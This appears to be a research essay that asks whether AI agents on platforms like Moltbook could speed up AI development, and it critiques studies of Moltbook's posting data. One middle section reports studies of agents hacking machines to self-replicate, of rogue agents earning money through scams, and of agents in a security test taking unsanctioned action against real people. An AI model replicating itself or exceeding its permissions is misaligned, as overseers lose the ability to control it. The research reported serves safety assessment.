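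There are also more machines to run agents on. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold over the year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Delays in building data centres could postpone the use of some of these chips.

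Agent activity on one site can rise a hundredfold in a few months even if total agent activity worldwide can grow only 4.6-fold in a year. If the share of agents that use the site goes from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, activity there grows a hundredfold while the total stays the same.

Many people haven't yet found uses for AI abilities that are already available to buy. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reported in August 2026 that, in a survey of 1,106 employed US adults, one in five said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor. One survey can't show how fast this practice is spreading, but if the other four in five took it up, it would become five times as common with no improvement in the models.

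### How steady improvement can look like a leap

Ability can grow smoothly while its effects jump. If a job has 50 steps and a single failed step ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes about 8 per cent of its jobs (0.95⁵⁰). An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 61 per cent.

| Reliability per step | 10-step job | 50-step job | 200-step job |
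|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | almost never |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | almost never |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A sudden change in what agents get done is compatible with steady improvement in their ability, such as the straight line that Epoch AI finds in its index of general ability since September 2024. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, an owner who tries it on a 50-step job will probably give up. At 99 per cent, the agent finishes the job more often than not, and the owner may hand over every job of that kind, so the number of actions jumps along with the success rate. The longest job that an agent can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, which gives 14 steps at a 5 per cent error rate and 69 steps at 1 per cent.

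The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent can't undo a mistake. In practice, errors may cluster. In an extreme case, an agent might get every step right in 95 per cent of its jobs and every step wrong in the rest. Its reliability per step would still be 95 per cent, but it would complete 95 per cent of its jobs instead of the 8 per cent calculated.

Correcting errors also raises the share of jobs an agent completes. If an agent with a 5 per cent error rate corrects four out of every five mistakes, only 1 per cent of steps stay wrong. It then completes 61 per cent of the 50-step jobs, although it makes mistakes as often as before. The model may have become better at noticing its errors, which would be a gain in ability. But ordinary software can also catch some errors, for example by running tests on the agent's code and sending back the failures.

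Cheap repetition can have a similar effect. If a model has an 8 per cent chance of succeeding at a job, twelve independent attempts give about a 62 per cent chance that at least one will work. A twelvefold fall in price therefore raises the same model's chance of success from 8 to 62 per cent for the same money, provided somebody can recognise the good result. At Roodman's rate, prices fall that far in about a year. Repetition helps much less when the failures share a cause, because a model that misunderstands the job may misunderstand it all twelve times.

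Prices can also move in jumps. Half the total change in Zhu's main index came in February and September 2025, because important new models entered the market in those months. The index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish news report on Epoch's study, mentions some tasks whose cost stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. If many owners are waiting for an agent to cost less than some amount, one such drop can lead them all to start using one at the same time.

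### Criteria for telling spread from takeoff

In this report, a takeoff means growth in AI ability driven by Good's loop. Better AI isn't enough to show a takeoff, since AI has been improving for years, so the table puts ordinary progress between the spread of existing ability and takeoff.

| What to check | Spread alone | Ordinary progress | Takeoff | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
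| Kinds of task | Old tasks, more often | Some new tasks | New tasks at an increasing rate | Outside testers with records of what earlier models could do |
| Best result on a fixed budget that could already pay for the best model | No change | Improves | Improves faster and faster | Outside testers who record costs |
| An older model with the new tools and the same budget | Does as well as the new one | Fails at some of the tasks | Falls behind faster with each new model | Anyone with access to the old model, or its developer if it has withdrawn the model |
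| Progress with computing power and staff held constant | No gain in ability to sustain | Continues but doesn't keep speeding up | Keeps speeding up | AI companies directly, outsiders only through estimates |
| New generations of models | Agents multiply without one | Similar gains at similar intervals | Each arrives sooner and improves more, several times in a row | The public for released models, companies for unreleased ones |

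The budget has to be large enough to pay for the best model at the start. A buyer spending one cent a question could get the 75 per cent score from Tabarrok's example in mid-2026 but not in January 2025. The buyer would see a large improvement, but only because an existing ability had become affordable.

Gundlach and colleagues find that scores on GPQA Diamond improve at about half the usual rate when they hold the cost of running the test constant. The effect is much smaller on tests of competition mathematics and software engineering. The cost of running frontier models has risen three- to eighteenfold a year because the models are larger and reason for longer.

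Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a more favourable finding, that the length of task models can complete at least half the time grows just as fast when the AI's cost is limited to a fraction of a person's, from a quarter down to a thirty-second. The two findings are compatible because a limit set as a fraction of human cost allows more money for a longer task, while Gundlach and colleagues hold the cost of the same test constant. Redwood Research also warns of a selection effect, because models complete few long tasks, and those are probably the ones that happen to be cheap.

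Falling costs also bear on Tadepalli's requirement that research output per unit of computing power rise fast enough. In his calibration, each doubling of total research effort brings about 1.07 doublings of automated research labour. Anything above 1 would meet the requirement, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Falling retail prices are at best a rough guide to efficiency progress, because prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper or profit margins shrink.

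Success at new tasks and better results on a fixed budget can rule out the spread of existing ability as the whole explanation, but steady progress by human researchers can produce both. Shorter gaps between models are more suggestive of a fast takeoff, though extra computers and staff, or smaller updates, can shorten them too. People outside the companies can apply most of the table to a crowd of agents, but they need the companies' data for the most important check, which holds computing power and staff constant.

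### When spread pays for faster progress

Spread can contribute to progress through the revenue loop that Cunningham and colleagues think is already operating. OpenClaw is free, but an owner who connects it to a company's paid model adds to that company's revenue, while one who runs a downloaded model at home does not. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that developers have to justify the enormous cost of training economically over time, and that deployment is an important way to do so. Deployment also produces data that developers can use to improve their models.

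Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It puts the growth in this spending at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and that Anthropic's was probably growing even faster because the company was catching up in revenue and funding.

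Some of this money comes from investors who expect future customers, so spending can grow faster than adoption for a while, but companies can't count on unlimited demand. Technologik quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that he can't buy $1 trillion of computing power a year in 2027 because the company would go bankrupt if growth turned out to be fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

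In this mixed case, new models might arrive sooner and improve more, just as in a takeoff, but the speed-up would depend on computing power that takes time to buy and install. Customers and researchers can also compete for the same machines. *The Epoch Brief* finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so a sudden increase in the number of agents could leave less computing power for research in the short run.

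## Tracing how agents acting online could speed up AI development

Agents acting online can start a takeoff only if something they do leads to better AI models. They can post and trade on a public site for years without affecting the next generation of AI. There are five plausible routes from their activity to better models.

1. Agents earn or take money and buy computing power with it.
2. Agents copy themselves to other machines and stay there.
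3. Agents do AI research outside the laboratories.
4. Agents pass useful tools, code and prompts (written instructions for a model) to one another.
5. The agents' activity gives an AI developer training data or revenue.

A route fails if any one of its steps fails. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step toward a catastrophe doesn't automatically support the whole pathway, and the same applies to a takeoff. An agent that opens a bank account has taken one step on the first route, but it is still far from producing a better model.

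### Why using a model doesn't change it

A model's abilities lie mostly in its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and that don't change when the model runs. When an OpenClaw agent uses Claude through a paid connection, it sends text to computers that run the model and gets text back. The agent never receives the weights, so it can't copy or edit them without breaking into the company's systems. Some companies retrain a copy of a model on a customer's examples, but that doesn't alter the model everyone else uses. An agent can change the weights itself only if it runs a downloaded model on machines it controls.

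According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, text files define how an OpenClaw agent behaves, and the agent reads the one describing its personality at the start of every session. The agents also install tools, fix bugs and update their notes with what they learn.

Suppose an agent wastes an hour because an airline's site accepts dates only with the month first. It saves a note about this and books the next flight in five minutes. If it posts the note, ten thousand other agents can each save an hour. But the model hasn't changed, so the agent will make the mistake again if someone deletes its note. A different model with access to the note would get the date format right on its first try.

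In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, varying the personality file, the file of rules and memory settings, and the underlying model.

New weights can make a model better at problems that no note covers, possibly including the design of its successor, while a note helps mainly with what it describes. The model also has to reread the note in each session where it matters, which uses up some of the limited text it can take in at once.

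### Buying computing power

To improve AI by spending money on computing, agents would have to get the money, find a seller who accepts them as customers, and use the computers better than whoever would otherwise have had them. The last condition matters because buying or renting chips that another AI developer wanted doesn't add to the world's supply.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested some of the early links. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the best models did well at simplified versions of tasks involved in obtaining money and computing power, such as passing identity checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI also examined over 1,000 public connectors that let AI systems use financial services. From December 2024 to July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let agents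 carry out transactions instead of only reading data. These findings make the early links plausible, but they don't show an agent supporting itself in the open market.

Cost is a bigger obstacle. Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a single training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs). This rough comparison assumes that agents rent H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, for $2 an hour each. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its peak, and training might achieve 40 per cent of that, so one chip would do 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour.

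| Money spent | Chip-hours | FLOP | Share of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5,000 | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 1/70,000 |
| $1 million | 500,000 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1/700 |
| $100 million | 50 million | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 1/7 |
| $700 million | 350 million | 5 × 10²⁶ | all of it |

The price and the 40 per cent are assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. At half the price, $1 million would still buy only about 1/350 of the run. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million every 13 or 14 minutes.

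Agents might still gather a lot of computing power over time. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found no decisive barriers to rogue agents multiplying at scale, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. The summary mentions scams as a source of income and suggests that such agents could grow to the equivalent of millions of people. But with 10,000 H100s, they would need about four years to repeat the largest training run, and the leading companies would presumably have more advanced models by then.

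### Copying themselves and persisting

An agent can easily copy its notes and framework, since they are small files, but the new agent still depends on someone's model. If it uses that model through a paid connection, the company providing it can cut it off. A fully independent copy also needs the model's weights and a machine powerful enough to run them.

AISI divides the skills a model needs to copy itself independently into four groups: obtaining resources, obtaining the weights, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running. It tests them with 20 evaluations made up of 86 tasks. On 11 of these evaluations, the success rate rose from under 5 per cent for the best model of early 2023 to over 60 per cent for two frontier models by summer 2025. These two models did best at the early stages and struggled to install copies and maintain access to the machines.

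These tasks are simplified, and AISI cautions that success on them doesn't guarantee success in a real setting, where an agent would have to complete several stages in a row undetected. If it had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. AISI judged that the models it tested were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and it found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

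In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence by telling agents to break into a purpose-built machine and install a working AI model there. The table leaves out attempts in which the model refused.

| Model | Released | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
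| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |

Claude and GPT run on their developers' computers, so the agents had no access to their own weights and could not copy themselves. They instead installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a downloadable model, which succeeded in only 19 per cent of its own attempts on the same kind of machine. An Opus 4.6 agent that installs Qwen therefore creates an agent much less capable than itself.

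Downloadable models have copied themselves to other machines. In one demonstration, a smaller Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction, before Air and colleagues stopped it. In separate tests with a larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19 per cent for the first copy, 9 per cent for a copy made by that copy, and 6 per cent for the next. The machines had different weaknesses at each stage, so the falling rate doesn't necessarily mean the copies were getting worse.

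All the target machines had a deliberate weakness and no layers of defence. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compares many such test environments to "soft jelly". He points out that sending about 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every copy would be very noticeable. Outside a test, an agent would have to find weakly defended machines with powerful enough chips.

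Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they assessed point in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. Their review was published in October 2026 but covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it can't be used to interpret the jump to 81 per cent. That jump is a good reason to worry about security, but real defences could still stop most attempts.

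Even successful copying doesn't make AI better. A population of copies grows if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. At a 6 per cent success rate, each copy would have to try about 17 suitable machines to reach that threshold. Burtsev's R works similarly but counts improvements, so a thousand identical copies of a model don't count towards it.

Self-replicating agents could speed up AI development by capturing machines to use for training. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Opus produced 13,000 replicas in twelve hours in a simulator built by Air and colleagues. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of weak targets, and the researchers call the result an upper limit. If each replica held two H100s, the number that the larger Qwen model used, the resulting 26,000 chips would need about a year and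 a half to match the largest training run, even at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed for rented chips. Machines scattered across the internet would probably be much less efficient, because training on many chips requires them to exchange a great deal of data.

### Doing AI research outside the laboratories

Agents might speed up AI development more by finding better ways to train models than by training a huge model themselves. Much AI research consists of finding small gains in efficiency, and the essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that much of that work is software engineering, which AI already does well. In principle, an agent could do some of this work from a rented computer.

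An agent could afford small experiments. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token, so retraining a downloaded model with 30 billion weights on a billion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At the prices assumed earlier, that costs $250, which a person might give an agent out of curiosity. The agent would end up with a modified version of a model that was already behind the best closed ones. Retraining might improve it at a particular job or make it worse.

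To contribute to a takeoff, the agent would have to find something that laboratories don't already know and that still works in their much larger models. Cunningham and colleagues note that many past advances helped mainly in large training runs. An outsider can't afford to test its ideas in runs that large. The agent would also need good research ideas. The essay, written in early 2026, describes coming up with them as the models' greatest weakness and says the models were also unreliable at running experiments over several days. Newer models may have improved at both, but outside agents would still lack the computing power of a laboratory.

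A discovery then has to pass testing and get into a later model, and Burtsev points out that the results of even highly autonomous research can fail to do so. Laboratories read published work, so an outside agent's discovery could end up in a later model. A result that other researchers had reproduced and a developer had used would be evidence of this, but a thousand agents posting ideas about AI architecture would not.

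According to the essay, laboratories will automate their own research on a huge scale, "almost entirely behind closed doors". So the public probably can't see the agents most likely to speed up AI research.

### Passing on tools, prompts and code

Agents can share something useful without much money or stolen machines. One agent writes a file, and others find it, judge it worth using and run it.

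Agents have shared working methods without being asked. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports that during an AISI security test in July 2026, separate agents found one another on the internet and began using the same account, and one posted instructions for sharing it. AISI's *Incident Report* records unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. The security problem was serious, but the information the agents shared was about their task and didn't improve the models.

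Better tools can greatly improve performance even when the weights stay the same. On a software engineering test, AISI compared the strongest models in a basic framework with the strongest agents, which used the best frameworks from outside developers. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the better frameworks raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent. Historically, even the newest model in a basic framework didn't match the best agent built on the previous generation of models on this test.

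This makes shared tools a more serious route to faster AI development than the contents of Moltbook might suggest. AISI's latest results show the gap closing, though AISI can't tell whether frameworks now matter less or the test has become too easy. The comparison also doesn't show that agents invented the frameworks or improved them by talking to one another.

A shared tool can also bring a large gain just once. If ten thousand agents adopt a program that halves the time they spend on email, adopting it again won't reduce that time further. The program leads to further gains only if it helps someone make the next improvement.

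### Supplying training data and revenue

Developers can benefit from what agents do online even if the agents don't intend to help. They can train on the agents' public posts or, if customer agreements allow it, learn from records of the work agents do through the developers' services.

The posts are unlikely to matter much as training data. Moltbook had about 530,000 posts and comments soon after it opened. If they averaged 100 tokens each, they came to 53 million tokens, or about five millionths of an assumed training set of 10 trillion tokens. Existing models would also have written much of the text, so a new model might not learn much from it.

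Records of completed jobs could be more useful. An agent that repairs a program leaves a record of what it tried and whether the program then passed its tests, and a developer can train a model to repeat the attempts that worked. But the models that the agents are using stay the same until the developer has collected the records, removed the bad ones, trained the new model and released it. Anyone who claims that agents improved a model this way should be able to name the later model and the data it was trained on.

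Agents acting online most clearly speed up AI development by bringing in revenue for developers, but the agents on a single site would contribute little. If 50,000 agents each cost their owners $5 a day, the developer would receive about $91 million a year. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to nearly $40 billion a year, over 400 times as much. Agent use across the whole economy could pay for far more computing power, but installing it takes time, so a week of heavy agent activity can't suddenly speed up progress.

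### Whether small gains could feed one another

Burtsev's result for networks is the best argument for taking shared tools seriously. Improvements that pass between research groups can amplify themselves even if they would die away within each group alone. So shared tools could still speed up AI development even if online agents can't improve AI by themselves.

An invented example shows how little might have to come back to the laboratory from online agents. Suppose that each unit of improvement in a laboratory leads to 0.8 units of further improvement there, while each unit among online agents leads to 0.5 further units among them. Each unit in the laboratory also brings the agents 2 units, because better models help them a great deal. The outcome then depends on how much the laboratory gains from each unit of improvement among the agents.

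| Units returned to the laboratory | Eventual multiplication per round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | Improvements die away |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | Improvements die away |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | Threshold |
| 0.10 | 1.12 | Improvements amplify |

A return of 0.05 is enough to reach the threshold, because the product of the two transfers, 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, then equals the product of the two shortfalls from 1, (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1. With no return, the laboratory gains nothing from the agents, however much it helps them.

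The return, which nobody has measured, therefore matters more than how much agents share. Burtsev's model also counts an improvement only if it reduces the resources needed to complete a fixed set of research tasks. A shared item counts only if it makes AI research more productive, reaches someone who builds models, and helps produce further improvements.

Advice on automating an Android phone doesn't pass this test, and neither do instructions for sharing an account, unless the account is used for AI research. Programming tools are better candidates, because AI research involves a lot of programming and laboratory staff can download good ones like anyone else. If agents wrote such tools and laboratories used them, the return would be above zero. AISI found that good frameworks help agents write software, but its results don't show that agents online have helped improve any laboratory's next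 model.

Skills might also help agents write better skills, so improvements could amplify among the agents for a while without a laboratory. But while the weights stay fixed, the agents can only get better at using the model's existing abilities. They would probably find the most useful instructions first, so R would eventually fall below 1 unless someone supplied a better model.

A convincing case for this route would trace one improvement from an agent's work online to a further improvement in AI development. For example, an agent might post a program that makes training experiments 10 per cent cheaper. A laboratory might then adopt it and use the savings to train a model that finds a further saving. That would show that one improvement had helped produce another, but only several such rounds with growing gains would show amplification.

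## Checking who is acting and whether they respond to one another

Moltbook works much like Reddit. Agents post in communities on particular topics, comment on posts and vote them up or down, while people are only supposed to watch. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours of the site's opening in late January, and that by 31 January it was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day.

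The site became famous for strange posts in which agents discussed whether they were conscious, wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete and seemed to be inventing a private language that people couldn't follow. They also founded a mock religion, Crustafarianism, whose first post announced that "63 Prophet seats remain". Screenshots of such posts were spreading when Musk wrote of the singularity and Karpathy called the site "takeoff-adjacent", meaning only that it resembled a takeoff.

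Several research teams downloaded Moltbook's public data and tried to work out who was posting and whether the agents influenced one another. This makes it the best case for practising the next two checks, even though writing a manifesto there doesn't train a model, whether a person or an agent writes it.

### Who could post on Moltbook

Soon after the launch, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read Moltbook's database. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but they belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, or 88 agents per account. Nothing limited how fast a person could register agents, so a short program could add thousands. As Li recounts, the news site 404 Media then found that the exposed database let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, checked several of the most widely shared screenshots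 and found that they either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site.

The ratio of 88 to 1 applies to registered agents, most of which had not posted or commented by October. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found about 185,000 that had, roughly 12 per cent of the 1.5 million.

The ratio looks quite different among the agents that took part. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found that, of 106,916 X (formerly Twitter) accounts that owners had linked to their agents, all but eight had exactly one agent. They conclude that nobody was running agents in bulk. But X accounts are easy to open, and 71 per cent of these had neither a profile picture nor a description. A person who wanted 500 agents could have opened 500 accounts, so the number of people behind the active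 agents remains unknown.

A post can also be partly a person's work and partly an agent's. An owner might paste in a finished text, tell the agent to write about religion, or give it a mystical personality and leave it alone for a week. The agent acts on its own only in the last case, and even there the owner has made some subjects much more likely than others. All three posts could look the same on the site. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how material spreads online, analysed about 47,000 posts from the first three days and called their attribution "fundamentally ambiguous", which seems right for any single post.

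### Telling people from agents by their timing

Li tried to do better by looking at many posts from each account. OpenClaw, the program that ran many of the agents, wakes an agent at set intervals to do its routine tasks. Moltbook's instructions originally told agents to leave at least four hours between visits. An agent should therefore post at fairly regular intervals unless its owner keeps intervening.

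Li measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, the coefficient is 0. If the gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is still four hours, but the standard deviation is about 5.2 hours and the coefficient is 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided.

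The sample contained 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over 14 days. The method requires at least five posts per agent, and only 9,838 agents had that many, so it could not classify the other 82 per cent. Of the agents it could assess, it labelled 15.3 per cent as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as undecided.

These percentages are only as good as the link between regular timing and autonomy. The invented accounts below show how easily it can fail.

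| Who decides what to post | Timing | Coefficient | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| Agent | Visits every four hours, posts on a random half of visits | 0.71 | Undecided |
| Agent | Every four hours for five days, then every half hour for five days | 1.24 | Human-influenced |
| Owner | Pastes in a text at nine every morning | 0 | Autonomous |

The second account matters because the instructions let agents decide at each visit whether to post. If an agent posts on a random share p of its visits, the coefficient is √(1 − p), so the agent counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three quarters of its visits.

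Something like the third case may have happened on a large scale. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that the interval between visits changed from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. Li's sample runs from 27 January to 10 February, so it includes this change, and an agent that followed the instructions perfectly could look erratic.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also examined the 100 most active agents that were still running near the end of their own 40-day sample. By their measure, 99 of them had irregular timing, yet they were plainly automated. The busiest performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. Irregular timing therefore doesn't prove that a human is controlling an agent. This isn't a direct test of Li's method, because Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at comments as well as posts and set the threshold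 for irregularity at 0.7.

### The shutdown that was meant to validate the method

Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-driven against which to check the method, so its main support came from an unplanned shutdown. The security flaw forced Moltbook offline, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand when it reopened. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after reopening, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this to show that people had been driving the irregular accounts and returned quickly.

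The reported dates of the shutdown are inconsistent. Li says the site closed at 17:35 on 31 January and reopened at 13:25 on 3 February, which is about 68 hours, but calls it a 44-hour shutdown throughout. Two other studies found the site busy on 2 February, when, by Li's dates, it was closed. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 7,899 posts that day, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports nearly 20,000 agents interacting. Neither study has any comments for 1 February.

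A closure of 44 hours from the stated time would have ended on the afternoon of 2 February, which fits the other data much better. In that case, the "first six hours" in Li's analysis would have begun about a day after the site reopened, and the accounts it covers would not have been the first to return.

The study also contradicts itself about which accounts returned first. Its main argument is that human-driven accounts did, but it also reports that the share of autonomous accounts jumped from 9.2 to 47.9 per cent after the restart, and explains the jump by saying that autonomous agents resumed before their owners re-engaged. Even with correct dates, a quick return would mainly show that an owner was paying attention that day, since the owner could have reconnected the agent and then left it alone.

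A version dated five days earlier shows how much the results depend on choices of method. In that version, which covered fewer days and required only three posts per account, Li classed 26.5 per cent of accounts as autonomous and 36.8 per cent as human-influenced. Li also reported that accounts with irregular timing were more likely to have an owner with no followers and to post promotional material, which seemed to support the method. In the later version, neither the owners' profiles nor the content of the posts was significantly associated with timing. The comparison figure of 36.9 per cent in the shutdown test seems to be left over from the earlier version, since the overall share of irregular accounts in the later version is 54.8 per cent.

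Li says the work took under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain errors. Timing could still be a useful clue on a site with a fixed schedule where researchers know how some accounts are operated. On Moltbook, it doesn't give a reliable figure for how much of the posting people controlled.

### Where the famous posts came from

For each of six themes that had attracted attention, Li also searched for the first post, classified its author by timing, and measured how far the theme's share of posts fell after the shutdown.

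| Theme | Timing of the first author's posts | Fall in the theme's share |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | Undecided | 7.2-fold |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret language | Not classified | 1.6-fold |

The study's best-known result is that none of these themes came from a clearly autonomous agent. This is less surprising than it sounds, because only four of the six first authors could be classified. If 15.3 per cent of accounts are autonomous, there is about a 51 per cent chance that four accounts picked at random include no autonomous ones (0.847⁴).

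The falls after the shutdown are also weak evidence. Li treats a fall of more than twofold as a sign that people had been sustaining a theme, but interest in a fad declines anyway. "My human", the agents' phrase for their owners, fell further than consciousness did, even though Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's own instructions. A keyword search may also miss where an idea began. The search for consciousness counted the words "awareness" and "existence", and its first match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

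The fabricated screenshots, the marketing accounts and the flaw that let people post as agents are better and more direct evidence that people staged some of the spectacle. They are good reasons to distrust any particular viral post, but they don't show that people wrote most of Moltbook.

### How agents can agree without contact

Even if agents did write the posts, hundreds of them taking up the same subject on the same day does not show that they are influencing one another. They may have a common cause, just as two pupils who have never met can give the same wrong answer because they used the same textbook. Moltbook had several such causes.

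The simplest explanation for similar posts is a shared model. Two agents that run on the same model have the same weights, so they tend to give similar answers to similar questions. If both are asked what it is like to be an agent, both may write about losing their memory between sessions. Nobody knows exactly which models the agents on Moltbook used. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5 per cent named one in their profiles, but 89 per cent of those named Claude.

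Agents can also have the same instructions. Moltbook's file suggested, among other things, that agents share something they had helped their human with. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found "my human" in about 9.4 per cent of messages from the site's first three and a half days, and suggested that the phrase had emerged as a cultural norm. But the file used similar wording, so the agents could have picked it up there without reading one another's posts.

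A feed is another common cause. If the site shows the same post to a thousand agents, a thousand comments on it may appear within minutes. The agents may all be responding to the post rather than to one another.

Finally, several agents can have the same operator. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in the first part of Li's sample, and posted almost all of theirs on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. One script working through a list of accounts could produce this pattern, which looks like close coordination from outside. Li first attributes the accounts to a single person, then finds their comments so varied that several operators seem possible.

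Zerhoudi and colleagues give the best evidence that agents' behaviour can have a common cause, because they could watch the shared instructions change. Agents fetched a checklist from Moltbook's server at each visit and carried it out. On 14 February, Moltbook added a rule against promoting cryptocurrency in the main community, and the number of such posts there fell by 83 per cent, from about 24,000 a day to 4,200. Around 1 March, Moltbook redesigned the checklist, and the number of posts a day fell by 48 per cent. An observer who didn't know about the shared instructions might have thought the agents had agreed among themselves to behave differently.

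These are before-and-after comparisons with no control group, and other things were changing as well. Cryptocurrency posts fell partly because posting fell overall, and their share of the main community's posts dropped only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent. Another change, a limit on comments, had no visible effect. Still, the instructions explain some odd gaps in the agents' behaviour. For example, agents rarely voted on comments, and the checklist at first had no step for upvoting.

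### Whether agents answered one another

The simplest test for mutual influence is reciprocity, the share of links that are returned. If Ada comments on Ben's post, there is a link from Ada to Ben. The link is reciprocal if Ben also comments on something Ada wrote. A thousand agents that all comment on one popular post create a thousand links, but each link is reciprocal only if the post's author comments back to that agent.

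| Study | Posts | Comments | Period in 2026 | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 13,875 | 115,031 | 27–31 January | 19.7% |
| Price and colleagues | 20,040 | 192,410 | 28 January–8 February | 1.0% |
| Li | 226,938 | 447,043 | 27 January–10 February | 1.1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million | 27 January–9 March | 3.3% |

The large gap between Holtz and the others is probably due more to definitions than to a change in the agents. Holtz counts a reply to anything another agent wrote, including a comment. Price and colleagues, like Li, count only a comment on another agent's post. If Ada comments on Ben's post and Ben answers her underneath, Holtz records an exchange, but the others would record one only if Ben also commented on one of Ada's posts. Price and colleagues could also see at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments, so their 1 per cent is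 a lower limit.

Holtz's figure, the fairest measure of conversation, is still lower than the 30 to 70 per cent that Holtz cites for some human social networks. Comparisons with people can also mislead when definitions differ. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare Moltbook with a figure of 22 per cent for Twitter, but that figure measures people following each other, which takes less effort than replying.

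Price and colleagues found that attention was mostly one-way. None of the 20 accounts that commented most widely on prominent authors was among the 20 that drew the most attention from such commenters. One popular account received comments from 288 others and commented on only 12. Another, however, received comments from 423 accounts and commented on 401.

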